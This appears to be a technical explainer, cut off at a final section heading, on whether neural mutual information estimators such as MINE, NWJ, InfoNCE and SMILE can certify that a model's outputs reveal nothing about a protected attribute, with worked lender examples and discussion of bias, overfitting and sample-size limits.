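# Whether mutual information estimators can certify that a model's outputs reveal nothing about protected attributes

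## What a certificate of no leakage has to show

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers in fairness and privacy use it to measure whether a machine learning model's outputs reveal a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age group that the outputs should not disclose. A model can reveal such an attribute without receiving it as an input. Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* that other inputs may depend on the attribute, and the model's predictions can then depend on it too.

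A model's output may be a yes-or-no decision, a credit score, a vector of several hundred numbers or a passage of text. Any dependence between the output and the protected attribute counts as leakage, even if no one has found a way to infer the attribute from the output. A certificate is an upper limit on leakage, computed from finite data, that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. Whether mutual information estimators can supply one depends partly on how small the leakage must be to be harmless, and leakage that looks small in bits can still be harmful.

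### Mutual information for a discrete attribute

Write A for the attribute and Y for the output. The entropy of A, written H(A), is the average uncertainty about A before anyone sees the output. In bits, it is minus the sum of p(a) log₂ p(a) over the values a that the attribute can take. An attribute with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. The conditional entropy H(A|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once an observer has seen the output. Mutual information is the difference:

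I(A;Y) = H(A) − H(A|Y)

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture chapter *Information measures* shows that this formula requires only A to be discrete, so one definition covers outputs that are decisions, continuous scores, vectors or text. Sources that use natural logarithms give the result in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant low, medium or high, and that two groups of equal size apply.

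| Score | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Share of all applicants | Chance that the applicant is in group 1 | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 25% | 60% | 0.971 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.000 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 0.971 |

The last column is the binary entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), where p is the chance in the previous column. The average remaining uncertainty across all applicants is 0.25 × 0.971 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.971, or 0.9855 bits. The starting uncertainty was 1 bit, so the score leaks 0.0145 bits about group membership. One group receives high scores 1.5 times as often as the other, even though this leakage looks negligible.

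### What a value of zero means

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the protected attribute A and the output Y are independent, meaning that each possible output has the same probability in every group. A correlation coefficient, by contrast, can be zero even when two variables depend on each other. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of A, because an output cannot remove more uncertainty about A than there was. A text of any length can therefore leak at most 1 bit about a balanced binary attribute. The limit is lower when the two groups differ in size. If 1% of people belong to a minority, the entropy of membership is about 0.08 bits, so a leak of 0.08 bits discloses membership completely.

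By the data processing inequality, processing an output without further access to the attribute cannot increase its information about that attribute. If the lender approves only applicants with high scores, low and medium scores both become refusals, and the leakage falls from 0.0145 to 0.0097 bits. This property is valuable to an auditor because an upper limit on what a vector leaks also holds for every decision that a later user derives from that vector alone.

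The condition about further access matters, however, because a certificate for an output on its own does not rule out leakage to an observer who combines that output with other records. An MIT OpenCourseWare example with two independent fair coin flips applies directly to an audit. Suppose the first flip is the attribute and the output reports only whether the two flips differ. The output is then independent of the attribute, but anyone who knows the second flip can recover the attribute exactly.

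Independence, known as demographic parity, is only one notion of fairness. Another is separation, or equalized odds, which requires output and attribute to be independent among people with the same true outcome. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) measures violations of separation with conditional mutual information, the information that the output carries about the attribute once the true outcome is known. The two notions can disagree. If 40% of one group and 60% of an equally large second group are qualified, a decision that is always correct satisfies separation but leaks 0.029 bits about group membership, so the model could not be certified as leaking nothing.

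### From bits to attacker accuracy

Bits are a poor guide to harm until they are converted into a more familiar measure, such as a parity gap. The parity gap of a decision rule is the difference between two groups' approval rates under that rule. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest parity gap that any decision rule could produce from the output. It equals half the sum, over all possible outputs, of the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities. In the lender's table, TV is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. The rule that approves only high scores produces this gap, since it approves 30% of one group and 20% of the other.

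TV also determines how well anyone can guess the attribute. An attacker is a classifier trained after the fact to predict the attribute from the output, and the best possible one names, for each output, the group in which that output is more likely. With groups of equal size its accuracy is

(1 + TV)/2

which for the lender's scores is 55%. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, use the same identity for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within the two groups, and in that form it holds for groups of any size.

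The link to mutual information is Fano's inequality, which takes a few steps for a balanced binary attribute. The attacker's guess is a processed version of the output, so by the data processing inequality it carries no more information about A than Y does. An attacker who errs with probability e leaves at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about A. The guess therefore carries at least 1 − h(e) bits, and so does the output. Putting in the error rate of the best attacker, (1 − TV)/2, and using the symmetry of h gives

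I(A;Y) ≥ 1 − h((1 + TV)/2)

Read backwards, the inequality turns an upper limit on the information into an upper limit on the parity gap.

| Upper limit on I(A;Y), in bits | Largest possible parity gap | Highest possible attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 51% |

When TV is small, the right-hand side of the inequality is close to 0.72 × TV², so reducing the guaranteed parity gap tenfold requires reducing the mutual information a hundredfold. A value that looks tiny in bits can therefore still allow a substantial parity gap. *InfoCensor* (Zheng and Li, 2022) derives a limit on attacker accuracy that needs no numerical inversion, (1 + √(1 − (1 − I)²))/2 with I in bits. This limit is somewhat looser, at 57% for 0.01 bits.

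The table gives worst cases, and the same number of bits can describe different harms. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) proves sharp upper and lower bounds on a quantity that equals mutual information when the protected attribute is binary and balanced. In bits, the information lies between 1 − h((1 + TV)/2) and TV. At the lower bound, every output shifts the odds slightly. At the upper bound, the model reveals the attribute with certainty for a few people and reveals nothing about the rest. A leakage of 0.01 bits can therefore mean a 12-point parity gap across the whole population, or certain disclosure for one person in a hundred and none for the others. Mutual information is an average, so an auditor who cares about the second case cannot rely on it.

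Averaging also hides harm to small groups. Mutual information weights each group's departure from the overall distribution of outputs by the group's size, so Zheng and Li warn that severe discrimination against a rare group may barely raise it. If a model approves 50% of one group and 30% of another, its decisions leak 0.030 bits when the groups are equally large, but only about 0.0012 bits when the second group makes up 1% of the population. Zheng and Li's remedy is to compute the measure as though all groups were equally common, which is also the setting in which the conversion table applies.

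A limit on mutual information gives a weaker guarantee when there are more than two groups. Another result of Zheng and Li implies that, with eight equally common groups, a limit of 0.01 bits guarantees only that each group's distribution of decisions is within about 0.17 of the population's in total variation distance.

One reason to measure leakage in bits, even though the parity gap is easier to interpret, is that total variation can fail to reflect the evidence that additional outputs provide. The textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) gives the example of two independent noisy observations of the same fair bit, where the second does not improve the best guess. Suppose each observation points to the right group 56% of the time. An attacker follows the observations when they agree and has to flip a coin when they disagree, so overall accuracy stays at 56%. But the mutual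 information almost doubles, from 0.0104 to 0.0207 bits, because it reflects evidence that will improve accuracy once there are more outputs.

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly leakage adds up over many outputs. If a batch of independent outputs all come from one of two groups, an optimal attacker can identify the group with error at most ε once the batch contains ln(1/ε)/(d ln 2) outputs, where d is the leakage of a single output in bits. For an error of 5%, 433 outputs suffice at 0.01 bits and 4,322 at 0.001 bits. An attacker who guesses from each output separately and takes a majority vote may need far more, though about 60,000 suffice at 0.01 bits. Repeated outputs about one person are seldom independent given the person's group, so these figures fit an attacker with records from many people in the same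 group better than one who follows an individual.

### Estimates, lower limits and upper limits

An auditor has only a finite sample, not the true distributions, and so can report three kinds of number. An estimate is a best guess at the leakage and may be too high or too low. A lower confidence limit is a value that the true leakage equals or exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. An upper confidence limit is a value that the true leakage does not exceed, with the same confidence.

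If the lower limit on mutual information is above zero, the model leaks. For a balanced binary attribute, a lower limit of 0.02 bits means that some decision rule produces a parity gap of at least 0.02. This is because the mutual information in bits cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' output distributions, which equals the largest possible parity gap. Zero is a valid lower limit for every model, so it doesn't show whether a particular model leaks. A successful attack also proves leakage, as Diaz and colleagues point out. If an attack fails, an attacker with a larger network or more side information may still succeed, so the failure cannot certify that there is no leakage. Diaz and colleagues do derive conditions under which failure is informative, including assumptions about the regularity of the audited model.

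To rule out leakage, an audit needs an upper limit on the mutual information, and it can rule out only leakage above that limit. Suppose two audits both estimate 0.002 bits. The first has an upper limit of 0.15 bits, which allows a parity gap of 0.45 and an attacker who is right 72% of the time. Only the second audit supports a claim that the model leaks little, because its upper limit of 0.004 bits caps the gap at about 0.07.

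An upper limit can also be uninformative. For example, a limit of 1 bit on leakage about a balanced binary attribute is true of every model. Jovanović and colleagues exclude uninformative bounds from their definition of a practical certificate, which they state for the parity gap. The bound must be below 1, hold with high probability for the data at hand, and make no assumptions about the data distribution or the classifiers that later users will train. A bound that holds only on average over possible samples, or only as the sample size approaches infinity, does not qualify.

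Much earlier work fell short of this standard because researchers used a trained attacker in place of the best possible one. The best attacker's accuracy bounds every parity gap from above, but nobody can compute it for the outputs of an unrestricted neural network. A trained attacker can at most match the best one, so its accuracy may be lower than the figure a certificate needs, by an unknown amount.

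According to the conversion table, for an audit to rule out a gap above 12 percentage points under any decision rule, its upper limit on mutual information must be about 0.01 bits. Ruling out a gap above 4 points requires a limit of 0.001 bits. Sampling error alone can be about this large. Polyanskiy and Wu show that entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average, by roughly (k − 1)/(2n) nats for k possible values and n observations. When mutual information between a binary attribute and an output with k values is calculated from such entropies, it is therefore too high on average by about the same amount. With 100 possible outputs and 10,000 people, a model that leaks nothing would appear to leak about 0.007 bits on average.

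An auditor can correct for a known bias in such a simple case. High-dimensional outputs have too many possible values for a table of frequencies to be manageable. The estimators commonly used for them mostly train a network to compute a variational lower bound on the mutual information, but a certificate needs an upper bound. An error of 0.1 bits would hardly matter to someone measuring a strong dependence, but here it is the difference between an attacker at chance and one who is right 68% of the time.

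## How variational lower bounds are computed and where they fall short

A variational lower bound cannot exceed the true mutual information when its expectations are exact, and an auditor tightens it by training a network. The simplest bound requires only a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the output. Many audits already train one as an attacker.

### An attacker's log loss is already an estimate

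Suppose the classifier looks at an output Y and assigns a probability q(a|Y) to each value a of the attribute. Its log loss for one person is −log q(A|Y), where A is that person's true attribute, and the average log loss over the population is the cross-entropy. The bound is

I(A;Y) ≥ H(A) − E[−log q(A|Y)]

To see why it holds, compare the classifier's probabilities with the true posterior p(a|Y), the actual share of each group among people who receive output Y. A classifier that always gave the true posterior would have a cross-entropy of H(A|Y), and the right-hand side would equal the mutual information. Any other classifier has a higher cross-entropy. The excess for a given output is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is the average of log p(a|Y)/q(a|Y) when a follows the true posterior. Therefore

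H(A) − E[−log q(A|Y)] = I(A;Y) − E[KL(p(·|Y) ‖ q(·|Y))]

The estimate falls short of the true mutual information by the average KL divergence between the true posterior and the predicted one. A KL divergence is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound, and it is exact only when the two distributions are the same. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, attribute this bound to Barber and Agakov and warn that it is generally impossible to evaluate, because the entropy of the predicted variable is often unknown. An auditor rarely has this problem, because a protected attribute usually has few values and its entropy can be calculated from the group shares.

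Any attacker trained with log loss is therefore a mutual information estimator. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) starts from the same identity to detect secrets that leak from computer systems through side channels such as response times. It expresses mutual information as the log loss of the best constant prediction minus the log loss of the best possible predictor.

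The lender's model from the previous section scores applicants low, medium or high, and its true leakage is 0.0145 bits. The table compares four attackers on this model to show how much the probabilities matter. It covers the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

| Attacker | Probability of group 1 after a low, medium or high score | Accuracy | Estimated leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
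| True posterior | 60%, 50%, 40% | 55% | 0.0145 |
| Cautious | 55%, 50%, 45% | 55% | 0.0109 |
| Overconfident | 70%, 50%, 30% | 55% | −0.0018 |
| Constant | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |

The overconfident attacker guesses the group as accurately as possible, yet its mutual information estimate is negative. An auditor who looked only at the log loss would miss a leak that they could detect from the accuracy.

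### From classifiers to critics

Researchers developed the better-known neural estimators for pairs of variables whose entropies are both unknown, such as an image and a vector computed from it. These estimators replace the classifier with a critic, a network f(a,y) that scores a pair made up of an attribute and an output. Training raises the scores of true pairs, which come from the same person, relative to shuffled pairs, which combine items from different people.

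Poole and colleagues derive these bounds from the classifier bound. A critic defines a set of predicted probabilities:

q(a|y) = p(a) e^f(a,y) / Z(y), where Z(y) = Σₐ p(a) e^f(a,y)

Dividing by Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When these probabilities go into the classifier bound, the terms in p(a) cancel against the entropy of A, which leaves

I(A;Y) ≥ E_true[f] − E[log Z(Y)]

Here E_true is the average over true pairs. If the attribute has two or three values, Z(y) is a sum of two or three terms, and the formula is the classifier bound in another notation. For a high-dimensional variable, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute for every y. The Donsker-Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE bounds each address this problem differently.

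**Donsker-Varadhan and MINE.** The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, a case of Jensen's inequality. Replacing E[log Z(Y)] with log E[Z(Y)] can therefore only lower the bound, and the result is the Donsker-Varadhan (DV) bound:

I(A;Y) ≥ E_true[f] − log E_shuffled[e^f]

The bound equals the mutual information when the critic's score is log[p(a|y)/p(a)] plus any constant. For the lender's model, this log ratio is 0.18 for a group 1 applicant with a low score, −0.22 for a group 0 applicant with a low score, and 0 for anyone with a medium score.

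Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, turned this bound into an estimator called MINE. Each training step draws a small batch of true pairs and forms shuffled pairs by reordering one of the two columns. The algorithm computes the DV formula with batch averages in place of expectations, then adjusts the critic's weights to increase the result. The logarithm biases gradients from small batches, so MINE corrects them using a moving average of e^f over recent batches. The estimate is the formula's value when training stops.

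A random reshuffle leaves, on average, one original pair intact in each batch of supposedly independent pairs. In *Mutual Information Estimation via f-Divergence and Data Derangements*, Letizia, Novello and Tonello (2023) use only reshuffles that move every item and find that this removes a cap on the estimates.

**NWJ.** The bound named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan removes the logarithm altogether. For any positive z and c, log z ≤ z/c + log c − 1. Setting c = e turns this into log z ≤ z/e, and the bound becomes

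I(A;Y) ≥ E_true[f] − (1/e) E_shuffled[e^f]

The ideal critic for the NWJ bound is 1 + log p(a|y)/p(a), with no freedom to add a constant. Belghazi and colleagues point out that for any fixed critic, the DV value is at least as high as the NWJ value. For example, a critic that scores every pair zero has a DV value of 0 and an NWJ value of −0.37 nats. The advantage of the NWJ formula is that it contains only plain averages, which can be estimated from a sample without bias.

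**InfoNCE.** This bound comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It uses batches of K true pairs. For each output in the batch, the critic scores all K attributes, and training raises the score of the correct one relative to the rest. As *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2020) describes it, this is a classification task with one correct answer among many candidates. The bound is

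I(A;Y) ≥ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log(e^f(aᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(aⱼ,yᵢ)))]

The original derivation of the InfoNCE bound relied on an approximation, but Poole and colleagues proved the bound without it. Its value cannot exceed log K, where K is the batch size. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also stays strictly below the true mutual information for any finite batch, even with a perfect critic. When the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. The shortfall matters much less for small leaks. With K = 64, a leak of 0.01 bits still allows an InfoNCE value of up to 0.0098 bits.

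**SMILE.** In the DV and NWJ formulas, a few pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of e^f over shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with a perfect critic the variance of this average over n pairs is at least (e^I − 1)/n, with I in nats. They propose a variant that clips e^f to a range from e^−τ to e^τ for some chosen τ:

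E_true[f] − log E_shuffled[clip(e^f, e^−τ, e^τ)]

Song and Ermon call it the Smoothed Mutual Information "Lower-bound" Estimator, and the quotation marks are theirs.

| Method | Sampled data | What training does | What the auditor reads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier bound | True pairs | Lowers the log loss of a classifier | H(A) minus the average log loss |
| MINE | True and shuffled pairs | Raises the DV value, with corrected gradients | The DV formula with sample averages |
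| NWJ | True and shuffled pairs | Raises the NWJ value | The NWJ formula with sample averages |
| InfoNCE | Batches of K true pairs, recombined within the batch | Raises the score of each output's true partner | The InfoNCE formula averaged over batches |
| SMILE | True and shuffled pairs | Fits a logistic regression that separates true pairs from shuffled ones | The DV formula with clipped exponentials |

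For a binary attribute, a critic has little advantage over a classifier. Given the same scores, the DV and NWJ values cannot exceed the classifier bound, because each adds a further inequality to it. Critics are more useful when the attribute is continuous or has very many values, such as exact age combined with postcode.

### Three sources of error

Write B(f) for the value of a bound when critic f meets exact expectations, as if the auditor had unlimited data. Let f* be the best critic that the chosen network could represent and f̂ the critic that training actually found. The total error then splits into three parts:

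I − estimate = [I − B(f*)] + [B(f*) − B(f̂)] + [B(f̂) − estimate]

The expressiveness gap, I − B(f*), is the information that no critic of the chosen design can capture. The optimisation gap, B(f*) − B(f̂), is what a better training run would have added. Neither gap can be negative, so they can only lower the estimate. The remaining term, sampling error, can have either sign.

Belghazi and colleagues prove that some network can make the expressiveness gap arbitrarily small, but this does not help an auditor decide whether a particular network is large enough. In *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared critics with two, three and six layers on Gaussian data with known mutual information. The deeper critics generally gave more accurate estimates, but their training was less stable at high learning rates.

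Theory does offer some guarantees on the error. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites a result for critics with one hidden layer of k neurons, trained on n samples of d-dimensional data. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

d^(1/2) k^(−1/2) + d^(3/2) (log k)⁷ n^(−1/2)

The term with n accounts for the limited data. The term without n accounts for the limited size of the network, and halving it takes four times as many neurons. The result holds for sufficiently regular distributions with bounded support, but an auditor who sees only a sample of outputs cannot verify that regularity.

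Such guarantees also tend to leave out the optimisation gap. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) defines its estimate as the maximum over all networks of a given size, but gradient descent may stop well below it. The DV objective for a deep critic is non-convex, as *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) notes, so training can stop improving without having found the best critic. *CCMI* (2019) describes MINE's estimates as very sensitive to the number of layers and hidden units, the batch size and the learning rate.

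An auditor cannot measure the expressiveness gap or the optimisation gap, because that would require knowing the true mutual information. A training curve that levels off at 0.001 bits looks the same whether the model leaks 0.001 bits or half a bit.

### A full bit of leakage with an estimate of zero

Suppose a lender's model decides whether to give each applicant a mortgage and whether to give them a credit card, and two groups of equal size apply. In group 0, half of the applicants get both products and half get neither. In group 1, half get only the mortgage and half get only the card. An applicant is in group 1 exactly when the two decisions differ, so group membership is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two output bits. Anyone who sees both decisions knows the group, so the leakage is 1 bit.

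Now take a critic that is linear in the output, with separate weights for each group:

f(a,y) = cₐ + uₐy₁ + vₐy₂

The lender approves 50% of each group for the mortgage and 50% of each group for the card. A linear score adds a separate term for each decision, so its average, m, is the same over true pairs and shuffled pairs. By Jensen's inequality, log E_shuffled[e^f] is at least m, so the DV value is at most m − m = 0. Setting all the weights to zero achieves this maximum.

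The best linear critic therefore gives an estimate of 0 when the true value is 1 bit. The same argument applies to NWJ, InfoNCE and the classifier bound, so for the last of these, a logistic regression attacker can do no better than random guessing. More data or a better optimiser would not help, because the entire error comes from the critic's limited expressiveness. If the auditor adds the product y₁y₂ as a further input, the attribute becomes a linear function of the inputs (y₁ + y₂ − 2y₁y₂), and the estimate can come arbitrarily close to 1 bit.

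A network with one hidden layer can also represent XOR, but training still has to find the solution. If every weight starts at zero, the gradient of the log loss is zero and the classifier never improves, leaving an optimisation gap of 1 bit. Random starting weights avoid this problem, which is one reason practitioners use them.

The example extends to larger outputs. If an attribute is the XOR of ten independent fair output bits, any nine of the bits together are independent of it, so a critic that sums terms involving at most nine bits each will still return zero.

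### Why estimates can also be too high

A critic's value is guaranteed to lie below the true mutual information only when the expectations are exact. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* proves that MINE is a lower bound in the limit of large samples, and infers that the probability of an overestimate is small. But with finite data an estimate can exceed the true value, sometimes by as much as the attribute's whole entropy.

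Overfitting is the most serious cause of overestimates. Long vectors and texts are usually unique to one person, so a large classifier can memorise which attribute goes with which output. Its log loss on the training data then approaches zero, and the estimate approaches H(A), the entropy of the attribute, even if the model leaks nothing. For a balanced binary attribute, H(A) is 1 bit.

Even a small classifier can overfit enough to matter in an audit. By standard likelihood theory, a logistic regression with d inputs and n training examples appears to extract about d/(2n) nats from an output that is independent of the attribute. With 500 inputs and 50,000 people, that comes to 0.007 bits, which is too large an error to ignore when the audit must rule out more than 0.01 bits.

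The problem often doesn't show up in published tests of the estimators. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) observe that many of these tests generate new synthetic data at every training step, so the critic never sees the same example twice. An auditor has a fixed set of records, so the critic has to train on the same examples repeatedly.

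MINE has a further upward bias, even when the critic has not overfitted. The formula subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, and by Jensen's inequality that logarithm is too low on average, so the result is too high. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's sampled estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

In the extreme case where the average contains only one shuffled pair, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the estimate is the critic's score for a true pair minus its score for a shuffled one. Multiplying all the scores by ten then makes the estimate ten times as large, so if the critic detects any dependence, training can increase the estimate without limit.

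With a good critic and a reasonable number of pairs, the bias is small when the leakage is small. For the lender's three scores, with a perfect critic and 100 independent shuffled pairs, the bias is about 0.0001 nats, or 1% of the true leakage. The bias grows quickly when the critic's scores vary widely, since rare pairs with very high scores can make up most of the true average and still be missing from the sample. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found that Belghazi and colleagues had overlooked this effect in their published guarantee on sample size. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the largest score the critic can give, not polynomially as the original theorem stated.

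Clipped estimators can overestimate mutual information even when the expectations are exact. Suppose A and Y are independent, so their mutual information is zero, and a critic gives every pair a score of 3. The DV formula returns 3 − log e³ = 0, but SMILE with τ = 1 replaces e³ with e and returns 3 − 1 = 2 nats. Logistic regression should keep the scores close to the true log ratio, which is near zero when little leaks, so a well-trained critic would then seldom reach the clipping threshold. However, Abdelaleem and colleagues saw SMILE overestimate on Gaussian data with high mutual information.

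Some estimators drop the average over shuffled pairs from the final calculation. Letizia and colleagues train a network to estimate the ratio p(a|y)/p(a), then report the average logarithm of that ratio over true pairs. Ryu and colleagues do the same after modifying InfoNCE, whose usual critic determines the ratio only up to an unknown factor. This reduces the variance, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because if the network's log ratios are all 0.01 too high, the estimate rises by 0.01 nats.

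Classifier-based estimates can lose the guarantee too, depending on how the auditor uses the predictions. Gupta and colleagues start from log loss, but the formula they compute averages the entropy of the predicted probabilities without comparing them with the true attributes, so even unjustified confidence counts as information. Applied to the overconfident attacker in the first table, the formula gives 0.059 bits, four times the true leakage. Gupta and colleagues recalibrate the probabilities to limit such errors, but with one of their two automated learning tools, recalibration sometimes led to overestimates on systems they had classed as not vulnerable.

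They also warn against converting accuracy into bits by taking the midpoint between the smallest and largest mutual information that an error rate allows. If 30% of people belong to a minority and the output reveals nothing, the best attacker always guesses the majority and is wrong 30% of the time. At that error rate, the mutual information could be anywhere from 0 to 0.28 bits, so the method gives a leak of 0.14 bits.

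### What held-out evaluation restores

The remedy for overfitting is to train the classifier or critic on some of the people, freeze it, and compute the bound on people whose records were not used in training. Because the frozen network does not depend on the new data, its average log loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected log loss. The classifier estimate therefore has an expected value of B(f̂), which cannot exceed the true mutual information. The expected values of NWJ and InfoNCE estimates computed on held-out data cannot exceed it either.

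On held-out data, a memorising classifier gains nothing from its memory and usually loses a lot, because confident guesses about new people incur a high log loss when wrong. A logistic regression with 500 inputs and 50,000 training examples would score about −0.007 bits on held-out data when there is no leakage. Such negative estimates are a normal result of fitting noise, and an auditor can report them as zero.

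Held-out data do not fully repair MINE, because the logarithm of a sample average is still too low on average. Pooling all the shuffled pairs into one average, instead of averaging the results of many small batches, makes the bias smaller. Poole and colleagues offer an exact repair, which uses the inequality behind NWJ with a better constant than e. The auditor fixes a positive number c in advance, for example the average of e^f over shuffled training pairs, and computes

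E_true[f] − E_shuffled[e^f]/c − log c + 1

on the held-out data. This is a valid lower bound for any c chosen beforehand, and when c is close to the true average it is almost as high as the DV bound. The same calculation works for a critic trained with SMILE, whose own clipped formula remains unreliable however much held-out data there are.

An estimate with the right expected value can still be too high in a particular sample, so the auditor also needs a confidence limit. For the lender's three scores and an attacker that uses the true posterior, the gain over a constant prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.2 bits across people. With 10,000 held-out people, the standard error is about 0.002 bits. If the estimate equaled the true 0.0145 bits, its 95% lower confidence limit would be about 0.011 bits. Because that is above zero, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that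 the model leaks.

Such a limit depends on keeping the classifier's predictions within a fixed range, such as 1% to 99%, because a probability arbitrarily close to zero can give a single person an enormous log loss. It is also better to subtract the classifier's log loss from that of a constant prediction on the same people than to estimate H(A) separately. When 30% of 10,000 people belong to one group, sampling error in the entropy estimate alone has a standard deviation of about 0.006 bits, and most of that error cancels in the direct comparison.

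Held-out data also lose their value if the auditor uses them to choose between models. An auditor who evaluates fifty critics on the same people and reports the highest estimate has started to fit the critics to those people. The auditor can choose a model on one part of the held-out data and report its result on another, or correct for the number of comparisons. Gupta and colleagues make this correction when they test their ten best models for leakage. Abdelaleem and colleagues add a rule for when to stop training, and repeat the estimate on smaller subsamples to see whether it drifts with sample size.

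None of this affects the expressiveness gap or the optimisation gap. Suppose the attribute is the XOR of the lender's two decisions. A linear attacker's held-out estimate is then close to zero with ten thousand people and even closer with ten million, even though the two decisions together reveal every applicant's group.

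## The sample-size ceilings and why they matter little for small attributes

The best-known negative results about mutual information estimators concern sample size. A guaranteed lower bound cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples, and some estimators become extremely noisy when the true value is large. These limits have almost no effect for a binary attribute, which carries at most 1 bit (0.69 nats), so they are unlikely to explain why an estimator misses a leak of one.

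### A ceiling on every guaranteed lower bound

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information, provided the bound holds with probability at least 99% for every possible distribution. For N of at least 50, the returned bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, whatever distribution the data come from. With 10,000 samples, this ceiling is 23.4 nats.

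The reasoning is easiest to follow in a related theorem of theirs about the KL divergence of p from q. This equals mutual information when p is the distribution of true pairs and q the distribution of shuffled pairs. Suppose a method knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. Now imagine a second distribution that draws from q most of the time and from p with probability 1/N. Two facts follow:

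- The second distribution gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so the divergence of p from it is at most ln N.
- N samples from the second distribution have at least a one in four chance of containing nothing from the rare component, and in that case they look exactly like samples from q.

A method that often returned more than ln N on samples from q would therefore also often return more than ln N on samples from the second distribution, where that answer would be wrong. A method that is valid for both distributions has to stay below ln N.

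The 2 ln N + 5 ceiling comes from a similar argument about entropy. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on the information is also a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy. If N samples contain no repeated value, the variable might have infinitely many values, or only a few dozen times N². Even the smaller number would rarely produce a repeat in N draws, just as a small group of people rarely share a birthday. The entropy in that case is about 2 ln N plus a constant, so a guaranteed lower bound cannot be higher.

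For a binary attribute, the theorem holds but adds no practical limit, because a valid lower bound cannot exceed 0.69 nats and the theorem's ceiling is already 12.8 nats at 50 samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) extends the ln N version to methods that have only samples from both distributions. That ceiling would fall to 0.69 nats only with two samples. When a linear critic returns zero for an attribute that is the XOR of two decisions, the cause is the critic's design rather than the sample-size ceiling.

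### The error in MINE's guarantee

The theorem contradicts the polynomial sample size that Belghazi and colleagues claimed for MINE. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to one step in the MINE proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expectation, given the range of the values being averaged. Belghazi and colleagues applied it to the exponentials e^f as though they had the same range as the scores f.

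If the scores lie between −10 and 10, their range is 20, but the range of their exponentials is about 22,000. The required sample grows with the square of the range, so mistakenly using the range of the scores understates it by a factor of about a million.

Auditing a binary attribute does not require such scores. For an ideal critic, e^f equals the ratio p(a|y)/p(a). When the two groups are equally large, this ratio cannot exceed 2, because p(a|y) is at most 1 and p(a) is 1/2. The auditor can therefore cap e^f at 2 without excluding the ideal critic. If one group makes up 1% of the population, the cap has to rise to 100, which is still manageable.

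### Variance that grows exponentially with the true value

Song and Ermon proved that, with a perfect critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance of an NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n. The same bound holds for MINE when n is large. Their proof uses the ratio r = p(a|y)/p(a). The variance of r over shuffled pairs equals its average over true pairs minus 1, and by Jensen's inequality that average is at least e^I.

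The same expression also gives an upper limit when the attribute has few values. Since p(a|y) is at most 1, the average of r over true pairs is at most the average of 1/p(a). That average is the sum of p(a)/p(a) over all values, which equals the number of values, k. With a perfect critic, the variance from the shuffled pairs is therefore at most (k − 1)/n, or 1/n for a binary attribute, however unequal the groups are.

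For the lender's low, medium and high scores, which leak 0.0145 bits, the variance of r is only 0.02. With 10,000 shuffled pairs, this adds a standard error of about 0.002 bits, the same as the error from 10,000 true pairs. The classifier bound avoids the shuffled-pair term because its probabilities add to 1 by construction.

### What InfoNCE returns for a fully revealed binary attribute

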